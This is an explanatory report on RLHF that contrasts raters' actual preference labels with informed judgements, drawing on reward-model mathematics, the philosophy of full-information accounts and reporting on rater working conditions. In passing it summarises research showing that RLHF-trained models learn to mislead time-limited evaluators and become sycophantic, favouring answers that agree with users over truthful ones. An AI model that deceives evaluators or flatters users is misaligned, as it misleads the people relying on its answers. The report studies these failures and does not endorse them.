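# Idealised versus actual human feedback: do raters' preferences match informed judgements?

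## How preference labels are collected and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the one they think is better. A second model learns to predict these choices, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Raters often have only minutes for each pair and no good way to check what they read, so their choices can differ from the ones they would make with more time, knowledge and evidence.

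A rater might compare two answers to a request for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the remaining items in their original order. The first answer has a friendly summary, a documented function under a heading, a discussion of running time and an example. Its function converts the list to a set and back, which is wrong because a Python set does not keep order. The second answer is a single line of code with no explanation, `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, which is correct because a dictionary keeps items in the order they were added. A rater with five minutes may well run the first function on the list 1, 2, 2, 3, get 1, 2, 3 back and approve it, since small whole numbers happen to come out of a set in ascending order. Testing it on the list 3, 1, 3, 2 would have exposed the fault.

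A *rater* is the person who judges the answers, and may be a paid worker, a specialist or a user of the product. A *preference label* records which answer the rater chose as better, which here is the broken code.

### From a choice to a trained model

Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers start with a model that only continues text and fine-tune it on examples of questions with good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. Then they gather prompts and sample two or more answers to each. They prefer to sample from the model in training or a closely related one, because models write differently and preference labels on another model's answers transfer less well.

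Raters compare answers, often on a scale that lets them show how strongly they prefer one. The scale may have five points, from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, or eight points with no tie. Anthropic used eight points in its early work but, like other developers, reduced each rating to a win for one answer before training. A rater who slightly preferred an answer and a rater who was certain of it would therefore leave the same label. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of those on offer, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong.

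Next, developers fit a *reward model* to the labels. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number, the reward r. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the polished function has a reward of 2 and the plain one a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 raters in 100 will choose the polished function. If the rewards were equal, it would predict 50 in 100, and if they differed by 3, about 95. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1, because only the difference matters.

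To fit the rewards, developers start with the known choices and look for the rewards that make those choices most probable. They do this by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the labels. If the polished function's reward is 1 higher than the plain one's, each label for the polished function adds 0.31 to the total and each label for the plain one adds 1.31. If 73 raters in 100 picked the polished function, the total is smallest when the difference equals log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. The difference in reward therefore measures how often raters choose one answer over the other, on a logarithmic scale. Whether the function works affects the calculation only to the extent that raters noticed.

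Real datasets rarely contain a hundred labels for one pair, so the reward model has to generalise by learning features that chosen answers share across many prompts. These features may include correctness and a tidy layout.

In the last step, the chat model, now called the *policy*, answers new prompts. The reward model scores the answers, so no rater needs to look at them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting point. Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, solves the same mathematical problem by training the policy directly on the labelled pairs. This method is simpler, but it uses the same labels, including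 any mistakes in them.

### Three rewards

Loose use of the term "human preferences" conflates three quantities, each of which assigns a number to an answer, given its prompt. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives each quantity its own symbol.

R* is the reward that developers actually want the policy to earn, such as the correctness of a program. Establishing it usually takes experts working without a time limit, often several per item, which costs too much for training at scale. R^human is the reward that people give in practice, typically one person working under a time limit. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, raters had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. R^train is the reward that the training algorithm uses, a cheap automatic imitation of R^human, usually a reward model of the kind just described.

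For the two Python functions, R* is 1 for the plain answer and 0 for the polished one. R^human favours the polished answer, 73 to 27, and R^train scores it one point higher. The reward model reproduces its raters' votes exactly, but the policy will still learn to write the polished version, which is broken.

R^train can also differ from R^human when the reward misrepresents what people would say. Wen and colleagues cite an older summarisation model that scored well on the automatic measure ROUGE while writing barely readable summaries. They regard this sort of failure as less harmful because people can recognise the bad output and reject it, whereas an answer that exploits a weakness in R^human gets past the evaluator. A second review helps only if the second person has more time, better tools or more knowledge than the first.

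This report examines the gap between R* and R^human, and how it affects R^train. R^human is *actual feedback*, the labels that raters give with limited time, knowledge and evidence. R* is harder to measure. Wen and colleagues could score it as right or wrong because they chose tasks with an answer key, but much of what people ask a chat model has none. The nearest substitute is *idealised feedback*, the labels that raters would give under stated better conditions, such as more time or the chance to run the code. A judgement made under such conditions is an *informed judgement*. Studies that measure the gap also need a *gold label*, the label they treat as correct, which may come from a known answer, a test or the verdict of untimed experts.

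The gap has two components, which affect training differently. One is random error, which is unrelated to the features of the answers. A rater might click the wrong answer, lose attention late in a shift, or guess because the two answers look so alike. Over many labels, such mistakes fall about equally on both sides and cancel out, so a developer can reduce the noise by buying more labels.

Systematic error shifts raters' choices towards answers with some feature, such as length or a confident tone. A hundred raters who clicked at random would split about evenly between the two functions. A vote of 73 to 27 for the broken one must have a common cause, here good presentation and a test that happened to pass. Adding ten thousand raters under the same conditions would make the estimate more precise but leave the error in place.

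### Who the raters are

Most of the large datasets come from paid raters. Developers either hire them directly or, more often, use data vendors such as Scale AI, which recruit and manage them. Lambert describes a smallish contract of about $500,000, in which labels arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. The early batches serve partly to calibrate the work, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of them than of later batches for poor quality. Raters for mathematics and code are in such demand that buyers must book them weeks ahead.

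Before the work starts, the buyer and vendor agree on instructions, often long documents with priorities and corner cases. A paid rater's label therefore reflects both what the rater likes and what they think the buyer wants. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow the instructions or their own values. Instructions can affect the gap between R* and R^human, because a good one ("run the code on an unsorted list") moves a rater closer to an informed judgement, while a vague one leaves room for the rater to choose the more polished answer.

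Users also rate answers, mostly without thinking of it as rating. Some applications show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and ChatGPT has at times shown two answers side by side and asked which one the user preferred. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a public website built around such comparisons. Visitors type any prompt they like, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one or choose a tie. Depending on the application, votes may be used only to compare finished models or may also go into training, and outsiders can seldom tell which. Users have an advantage over contractors because they know what the question was for. But users aren't paid to check answers, and someone who asks a medical question because they don't know the answer is badly placed to notice a wrong one.

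Hiring experts partly closes the gap between raters' preferences and informed judgements. A programmer will spot faults that a general crowd worker would miss, and a doctor will catch a wrong dose. But an expert with three minutes is still short of time, so the standard for R* requires both expertise and no time limit.

### Where human labels enter training in 2026

Human labels were once the only workable source of reward for chat models. Developers now also use automatic checks and labels written by other models, but they publish little about the mixture, so it is easy to misjudge how much they still rely on human labels.

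Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data platforms to help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and Google (2026) lists it again in its public summary of training content. Neither company says how much it uses. Lambert, who has built such training pipelines, writes that the balance between human and AI-written preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

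Automatic checks have replaced raters where an answer has a definite test. A program can compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run code against unit tests, and the outcome becomes the reward. In the Python example, one well-chosen test would have settled the matter without a rater. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that checking correctness leaves open which other qualities to reward, such as style, consistency and length, and by how much. Questions about a worrying symptom or a difficult letter have no unit tests.

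AI-written labels can replace human ones in the same pipeline. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, gave a language model a text and two candidate responses, asked which was better, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2". They did this twice with the order reversed, because models tend to favour a response for its position, and averaged the results. They then fitted a reward model to these labels and used it to train a policy. Human evaluators preferred this policy's summaries to a baseline model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels, a difference that could be due to chance. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%. The AI labels cost less than a tenth as much by the researchers' estimate, and the price gap has since widened. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more and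 one from a strong model costs under a cent.

These results are good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones without making raters like the outputs less, but weaker evidence about R*. Lee and colleagues had people rank the finished outputs and scored the AI labels by how well they matched human labels, so both measures of success were based on R^human. If the human raters and the AI labeller both tended to favour fluent but faulty summaries, neither measure would have shown it.

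Developers also use *rubrics*, lists of criteria for a given prompt that an AI judge checks one by one and combines into a single reward. One of Lambert's examples asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its rubric first includes the requirements that there be exactly five and that each come from a different culture and period, then lists softer criteria such as clarity. This provides something like a test for questions that lack one. People are still involved indirectly. According to *C2* (2026), which proposes a way to train a rubric writer from ordinary preference labels, most existing approaches take their rubrics from human annotators or from proprietary models.

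Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between the sources is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, while AI labels are low in noise and high in bias. This may well be right as a comparison, and it explains why a developer would keep paying a hundred times as much for human labels. But human labels are low in bias only relative to AI labels. Lambert's own chapter on collecting the data warns that raters favour long answers, certain formatting, strong openings and agreement with what the user already believes, and that these preferences easily pass into the finished model.

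## What would count as an informed judgement

A person can be better placed to judge than the usual rater if they have more evidence, more time or more skill, if they know how things turned out, or if they have reflected on what they value. These advantages can lead to different verdicts, so calling a judgement "informed" means little unless we say which ones the judge had.

### Five ways to improve on a rater's choice

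A man whose knee has hurt for a week asks a chat model whether he can still run a marathon in six weeks. One answer advises him to withdraw and rest. The other gives him a gentler training plan, cites a trial of runners with sore knees who kept training and recovered, and tells him he can probably race. After two minutes he picks the second answer, which is what he hoped to hear. In the table, one condition improves at a time and the others stay the same.

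| What improves | What he learns | What he now prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | He looks up the trial and finds that its runners were training for 5 km races | Withdrawing |
| Time | He rereads both answers for an hour and notices that the advice to withdraw assumes a swollen knee, which he does not have | The training plan |
| Skill | With a physiotherapist's training, he recognises his pain at night as a possible sign of a stress fracture | Withdrawing |
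| Knowledge of the outcome | He follows the plan and finishes the race uninjured | The training plan |
| Reflection on values | He realises that he entered to please his brother and would rather have his weekends free | Withdrawing |

Counting the rows would be a poor way to decide, because a possible stress fracture is a much stronger reason than a mistaken remark about swelling. The plan may have been a bad gamble even if he finishes uninjured, since that shows only that it worked once. Reflection changes what he wants from the answer but doesn't change the medical facts.

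Researchers can rarely provide any of these conditions in full, so they approximate them. For example, they can give raters a search engine to find more evidence. The runner could then open the trial, but he would still have to notice that the distance matters, and a search can also turn up bad sources.

Researchers often use the judgements of experts working without a time limit to estimate what a rater would decide with more time. But experts also have more skill, so when they disagree with a rater, it is unclear whether the rater needed training or only more time. Giving the same rater more time would separate the two explanations. Untimed experts also disagree with each other, so their judgements are an imperfect gold label.

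Unit tests can make up for a rater's missing skill when the output is a program. A rater who can't read Python can still see a test fail. But a test covers only the cases its author thought of, so the broken Python function could still pass.

Developers can learn about outcomes by asking users for a follow-up rating some weeks after they acted on an answer. The runner could report that he finished, but not what would have happened if he had withdrawn. Deliberation, in which people discuss or write down their reasons before choosing, serves as a substitute for reflection on values. This is especially hard to check, because no test or later event shows that someone has reflected well.

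### Preferences under full information

Philosophers have long ranked informed preferences above actual ones. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes a thirsty person who wants to drink from a glass but would not want to if they knew it held poison. Conversely, Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire for it. Raters can likewise choose a faulty answer that looks good or reject a good answer that looks strange.

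On a *full-information account* of well-being, what is good for a person is what she would want if she fully understood her options, including what it would be like to live with each of them. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. Under that test, if someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that one does more for her well-being. Sobel lists Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and the economist John Harsanyi among those who developed or endorsed such accounts.

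Harsanyi distinguished a person's *manifest preferences* from their *true preferences*. Manifest preferences are those shown in behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. A preference label records a manifest preference, and idealised feedback is an attempt to get closer to a true one.

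Brandt proposed a procedure he called "cognitive psychotherapy". Velleman (1988) describes it in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*. The person repeatedly and vividly pictures every piece of available information that could affect her desires. The information comes from the science of her day, other public evidence and logic, and nobody tells her what to value. For Brandt, "good" means whatever she would desire after this process.

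Railton asks what a fully informed version of someone would want the actual, less informed person to want. The distinction matters because informed people have different needs. A doctor doesn't need a plain explanation of stress fractures, but she would want one if she were in her patient's position. Similarly, the answer an expert rater would most like to read may not be the one that would serve the user best.

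### Whether one informed viewpoint exists

A full-information account requires a viewpoint from which a person could compare all the lives open to her. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this a "birds-eye point of view", one that takes in how each life would seem to the person living it. She, Velleman, Loeb and Sobel all doubted that anyone could occupy it. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

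1. To rank her options reliably, a person must know what each would be like for her.
2. She can know what some options are like only by having certain experiences or a certain character.
3. Some of these experiences and characters exclude one another.
4. So no single version of her could know what all her options would be like.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) concluded that the approach was unworkable. One of his examples concerns a person's possible first kisses. Someone who had experienced several of them in order to compare them would no longer know what a kiss is like for a person who has never had one. One could try to fix this by erasing each memory before the next kiss and restoring them all at the end. But the person would then be evaluating the restored memories from the standpoint of someone who has already been kissed.

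Rosati's example compares a life of close attention to other people's feelings with a life of stubborn indifference to them. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, contrasts this with choosing an ice cream. Eating licorice ice cream does not change a person's tastes, so she can try peach next and compare. But each of the two lives develops some sensibilities and stifles others. Rosati argues that an adviser able to appreciate both from the inside would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

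Velleman's difficulty arises even with a single fact. A person can take in the same fact as a sentence, a number or a picture, and each may affect her desires differently. Telling the runner that one in fifty people in his position is injured may move him less than showing him a photograph of one injured knee. Brandt's instruction to picture the facts vividly therefore does not determine which desires will survive.

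A good description can replace experience for many choices, but as a defence of the account this is least convincing where it is most needed, since a description of pineapple may leave someone who has never tasted it indifferent. Norlin's reply is better. He notes that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to accounts that require the adviser to know everything there is to know. They would not apply to an account that required everything the person is *capable* of knowing.

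Norlin's weaker standard is enough for most preference labels. A rater can choose between two Python functions without knowing what another life is like. The objection is much more serious when a user asks whether to have children or leave a religion, because the choice can change the person who would later judge it.

Rosati's second objection is that even if a fully informed adviser existed, people might have no reason to listen to that adviser. For example, a man may freely tell his friends their faults without understanding how much this hurts them. His adviser, an informed version of himself, would need empathy to understand the hurt, and might therefore want him to stop. But he has no empathy, and may not care what an empathetic version of himself would want. Murphy (1999) compares this worry with an old complaint about Rawls's theory of justice, that an agreement between imaginary people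 does not bind real ones. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals as part of what motivates them. If the man wants to be a good friend, his adviser's wishes connect with something he cares about. That seems right for people who hold such ideals, but it gives a man without them no reason to listen.

### Why idealise at all

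The philosopher David Enoch raised a different objection in his 2005 article *Why Idealize?*, which Sobel sets out and answers. Enoch compares idealisation to repairing a watch. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct, so a flat battery would not be a fault.

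*Subjectivism* is the view that things are good for a person because she desires them. If her desires fix what is good for her, as the imaginary watch fixes the time, there seems to be nothing for better-informed desires to track more accurately. A subjectivist could go back to actual desires, but this gives plainly wrong answers, such as that the thirsty person would benefit from the poison. Or the subjectivist could defend idealisation by saying that it gives the right answers. Enoch replies that a theory needs a better reason for its central device than that it fits the cases. He allows an exception for subjectivists who openly set out to revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel observes that many leading subjectivists did this.

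Sobel's main answer is that there is something independent to track, namely what an option would be like. Someone running a careful ice-cream tasting would have the tasters cleanse their palates, make sure they were equally hungry for each flavour, and vary the order. These precautions don't require a view about which flavour the tasters ought to like. They give each taster an accurate impression of every flavour, and her preference then settles which is her favourite. A desire that rests on a false picture of its object is, in a sense, a desire for something else. Enoch was not persuaded and continued the argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

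This dispute doesn't affect many preference labels. A drug dose is right or wrong whatever raters think of it, so informing raters makes sense for the same reason as repairing a watch, which is that it will make them more accurate. The dispute matters for questions of taste, such as which of two wedding speeches is funnier. Even there, Sobel's answer gives a developer a reason to insist that raters hear both speeches in full, but no reason to overrule their judgement afterwards.

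### The inner rational agent

Behavioural economists also try to work out what people would choose if their reasoning were free of errors, a practice known as *preference purification*. In one example, a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about medical risks. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose fitting a model of the patient's choices that includes common biases, such as giving too much weight to losses, then setting those biases to zero and using the corrected model to choose the treatment. One could treat a rater's labels in much the same way.

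Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, so that removing the faults reveals a complete and consistent set of preferences. They see no reason to think that such preferences always exist.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked students to value a coffee mug. Students who chose between receiving a mug and receiving money had a median valuation of $3.12. Others got the mug first and named the price at which they would sell it back, and their median was $7.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or some money, so the framing seems a poor reason for the difference. But this doesn't establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

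Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who is Joe with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but this may not settle which is better for him, all things considered. If it doesn't, he can take whatever is at the front, as Joe does, without making any mistake in reasoning. His choices would then depend on the layout of the counter.

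Similarly, if a rater choosing between two equally charming birthday poems tends to pick the one on the left, more time and knowledge might not change that habit, because the rater has no hidden preference to uncover.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by distinguishing *procedural* rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from *structural* rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Beck argues that an account based on structural rationality can make sense of purification without assuming an inner rational agent. This would answer the psychological complaint, but consistency alone doesn't determine the right price for the mug, since a student who said $3.12 both times would be as consistent as one who said $7.12 both times.

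The objection also has a limit, which Infante and colleagues acknowledge. When energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Calling this a mistake is fairly uncontroversial, because the ranking by price does not depend on what customers think. A rater who chooses a broken program over a working one makes the same kind of mistake.

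For the doubtful cases, the economists Bernheim and Rangel suggest relying only on preferences that stay the same when irrelevant circumstances change, and accepting that the rest are ambiguous. A developer could apply this to preference labels by showing a rater each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the rater's choice changes with the order.

### Versions proposed for AI

In 2004, well before RLHF became the standard way to train chat models, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed idealised human judgement as a goal for very powerful AI systems. Under his proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, an AI would estimate what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes where they agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

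In the simplest case, a man wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this can see that he would ask for box B if he knew it too. Yudkowsky recognised that most cases are harder. He used "spread" for uncertainty about the extrapolation's result, "muddle" for conflicts within a person's own wishes, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Great distance raises Rosati's worry about authority, because people may see no connection between the AI's conclusion and anything they care about.

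Enoch's objection has less force here than against subjectivism. One can use extrapolation to *find out* what is good for people without claiming that it *makes* those things good. The reason for idealising is then the same as the reason for repairing a watch, which is to get a more accurate reading. To address the lack of a single viewpoint, one variant would extrapolate a person from several starting points and let the resulting versions bargain and vote. This avoids the need for one adviser who has lived every life, but someone must still choose the starting points and the voting rule.

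In 2012, Paul Christiano, who later helped develop RLHF, set out a more formal proposal called *indirect normativity*. The designers first record a lot of data about how one person responds to various inputs. They define a mathematical model of that person as, roughly, the simplest program that would produce those responses. They then define an imaginary setting in which the modelled person has an enormous amount of time and computing power, can consult copies of themselves, and eventually writes down a function that ranks possible outcomes. The AI's goal is to maximise the function that person would write down.

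This process would be far too large to run, but nobody has to run it. The AI would treat the result as an unknown mathematical quantity and estimate it. At first, it could reason that a person who thought for a very long time would probably still not want everyone to die.

Indirect normativity is idealised feedback taken to an extreme, with one rater, one question and almost unlimited time. As in any very long deliberation, the person's values may drift, and nobody outside the process could tell drift from insight. The simplest program that fits the data may also not be much like the person. Practical methods such as amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with the help of many AI assistants, keep the basic idea but require much less extrapolation.

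### What a preference label is for

All these proposals idealise somebody's judgement, and whose judgement matters depends on why the developer wanted the label. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a rater can have.

On the *extension* model, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. OpenAI's InstructGPT team said openly that it was aligning the language model to its researchers' preferences, and it selected raters for their agreement with the researchers. On the *evidence* model, raters supply information the designers lack, such as whether a medical claim is true or whether a community finds a joke offensive. On the *authority* model, a representative group of raters has some right to decide how the system should behave because of who its members are. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature.

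Whether raters should follow their instructions or their own values depends on their role. Coyne notes that InstructGPT's raters were told to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". With this wording, raters have to guess whether to apply company policy, personal judgement or community standards. If they guess differently, they will disagree even when all of them are well informed.

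Being uninformed is clearly a defect on the extension model. A rater who approves the broken Python function has not judged it as the designers would have, and the designers can overrule the label. But raters most need to know what the designers want. An expert programmer who ignores the designers' wishes may extend their judgement less well than a novice who asks them about hard cases.

On the evidence model, a rater's lack of knowledge is a defect whenever the question is one of fact. Coyne recommends choosing raters for their knowledge and says that developers may leave out people who lack it. A label about a drug dose from someone who knows nothing about the drug is poor evidence. An exception is when the fact in question is what a community thinks. Respondents to a survey about offensive language need no special expertise, and replacing them with linguists would make the survey less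 accurate. The developer should also keep the share of raters who objected, because a split in the community is part of what the survey is meant to find.

Authority does not depend on knowledge in the same way, since citizens keep their votes even if they know little about economics. One of Coyne's examples is whether a chat model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The result is a matter of fact, but whether a widely used system should stay out of a political controversy is partly a question about who gets to decide. Political scientists would know more than a random sample of the public, but they would have no claim to represent it, so replacing the sample with experts would remove the reason for treating the verdict as binding.

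Ignorance can still undermine such a decision. Members of the public who have never seen a model decline a question may not understand what they are voting for, and then even a perfectly representative group's verdict would not express what its members want. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because jurors are chosen at random and because they tend to get the facts right. Courts improve those verdicts by giving the same jurors evidence and time to deliberate. A developer who treats raters as having authority can do that too, but replacing them with more skilled people would change who decides.

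## Why raters' choices depart from informed ones

A preference label can go wrong at several points before it reaches a reward model. The rater has to interpret the instructions, judge from what is on the screen, meet a deadline and satisfy whoever checks the work. Developers publish little about these conditions, so most of what outsiders know comes from journalists who have interviewed raters or seen leaked documents.

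### From the instructions to the score

Hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers to real users in an OpenAI programme called Project Lily. Cox (2026) describes the work in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media that draws on instruction guides, Slack channels and an interview with someone who works on the prompts. Contractors pick a task and read a user's prompt, sometimes with a whole conversation and a summary of that user's earlier requests. They then summarise what the user wants, and rate and criticise a set of answers.

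According to the Italian site Punto Informatico, the contractor compares four answers. The contractor must find at least three points that match or miss the behaviour OpenAI expects, score each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve), and give written reasons.

Summarising the user's aim probably produces more thoughtful ratings than a quick click. But a contractor who misreads the request may misjudge all four answers. If a developer turned the four scores into pairwise comparisons, that one misunderstanding would affect all the resulting labels, up to six.

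Contractors check for sycophancy, emojis, a patronising tone and claims of personal experience, such as "as a chef, I like to...". According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, they flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise assess factual accuracy. The instructions call for extra attention to medical, legal and financial answers that lack sources. But a contractor could follow every rule and still give a 7 to an answer with a wrong drug dose and a respectable-looking citation. Other teams may check the facts.

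One reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. Even a rater who makes no mistakes might therefore score the same answer differently a month later.

OpenAI told 404 Media that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before contractors see a conversation. The company acknowledges that the filter can remove too little or too much. Removing too much could hide a detail that a rater needs to judge the advice, such as a patient's age. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, after 404 Media's report OpenAI pointed to a page that tells users humans may review content to "improve model performance".

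Raters of Google's AI products have described harder conditions than those of the Project Lily reviewer, who earned over $50 an hour. In 2025 Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, for a Guardian article that the sociologist Casilli (2025) reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. One of them, the technical writer Rachael Sawyer, had to complete dozens of tasks a day in ten minutes each, and said the pressure led to panic attacks. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which also draws on the Guardian's reporting, reports pay of $16 to $21 an hour and says one rater felt pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

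An earlier Bloomberg report, summarised in OSNews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked*, mentions deadlines as short as three minutes. Six contract workers told Bloomberg that they had to assess answers on subjects such as medication doses and state laws without specific expertise. Wen and colleagues also allowed three minutes for a reading question in their experiment, so their time limit was not unrealistically short.

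Google told the Guardian that external feedback from its quality raters helps measure how well its systems work but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, these ratings affect training only indirectly, for example by influencing which version of a model Google keeps. The interviews are good evidence that such deadlines exist, but they can't show how many training labels come from people working under them.

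### Raters who use AI or stop trying

Checking the work is difficult too. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that companies supplying OpenAI with contractors have dismissed several for using AI to do their ratings. One contractor said that people use it "all the time". Another, who shared what they said was a termination letter, admitted using AI for "a little boost" and said the work gave them no joy. The report gives no rate, and some of these projects have more than ten thousand contractors, so even many dismissals could be a small share.

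Contractors who review other contractors' work look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. Their instructions describe AI detectors as unreliable and forbid reviewers to use them, or to tell the people under review what gave them away. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone whose misuse it confirms.

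Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. The contractor doubted this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too.

That is mostly right for random choices. In the earlier example, 73 raters in 100 chose the polished but broken Python function. If one rater in ten had clicked at random instead, its vote would have fallen to about 71 and the difference in reward from 1 to 0.88. If that tenth had deliberately chosen whichever answer they thought worse, its vote would have fallen to about 68. Neither change would have altered the winner, and the deliberate reversals would have slightly improved the data, because most raters preferred the wrong answer.

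Raters who secretly consult AI could do more harm. If a tenth of the raters asked the same chat model, and it always chose the polished function, the vote for the broken code would rise to about 76. These raters would also agree with one another perfectly, so a quality check based on agreement would rank them among the best. The developer would be paying human prices for AI labels that contain the AI's systematic errors.

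A strict ban also has a drawback, because it rules out honest uses of AI, such as asking a model to suggest a test that might break the code.

### Confidence, length and layout

Diligent raters make systematic errors too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to score the overall quality of model outputs and compared the scores with the specific errors workers marked. The scores reflected most kinds of error fairly well but gave too little weight to factual mistakes.

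The researchers then instructed models to write more or less assertively. They checked a sample of the outputs themselves and treated their own judgements as correct. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the writing was assertive.

Raters were less likely to notice a false statement when it was written confidently, so adding a separate accuracy score to the form would not fully solve the problem. A separate score would work better if raters merely liked confident prose, because they could still mark a false statement as false when asked about accuracy.

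Length and fluency can also outweigh accuracy. For *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji wrote deliberately flawed answers and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. A wrong date is harder to spot than a grammatical error because the reader has to know the right date or look it up.

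Users' votes on Arena, the public site for comparing anonymous models, show a similar pattern. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, added measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model. With length as the only such measure, the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γd)

Here, s is the general strength of the model that wrote each answer, d is how much longer answer A is than answer B, in standard deviations, and γ is the effect of length on the vote. The estimate of γ is about 0.25, so if two models are equally strong, an answer that is one standard deviation longer will win about 56 votes in 100. Lists, headers and bold type had much smaller effects, of about 0.03 or less. Adjusting for style changed the rankings noticeably. For example, GPT-4o mini fell and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

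Some of this preference for length is reasonable, since a longer answer may include a step that the shorter one left out. We can't tell from the votes alone whether raters were rewarding useful detail or padding. Wu and Aji's experiment is stronger evidence that raters were mistaken, because Wu and Aji put the errors into the answers and knew where they were.

### Agreement with the user

People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined about 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset on helpfulness. They used a language model to label how the two answers in each pair differed, such as whether one was more truthful, more authoritative or closer to the user's beliefs. From these features, a simple statistical model correctly predicted the rater's choice about 71% of the time,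 close to the 72% achieved by a large reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers, but the two preferences conflicted when the user's beliefs were wrong.

In this dataset, crowd workers usually chose between replies in their own conversations, so a reply that agreed with the user also agreed with the rater. A Project Lily contractor reads a stranger's conversation and has less reason to feel flattered by such a reply.

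Raters other than the user can still be fooled. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed crowd workers a common misconception with two answers, one that corrected it and one that argued persuasively for it. The workers had not taken part in the conversation and had no internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Taking the majority vote of five workers helped only somewhat. These workers had no belief to defend, so some of what looks like a preference for agreement may be an inability to tell which answer is true. Giving raters evidence would help with that inability, but avoiding a preference for agreement may require a rater other than the user.

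### The rater's state during work

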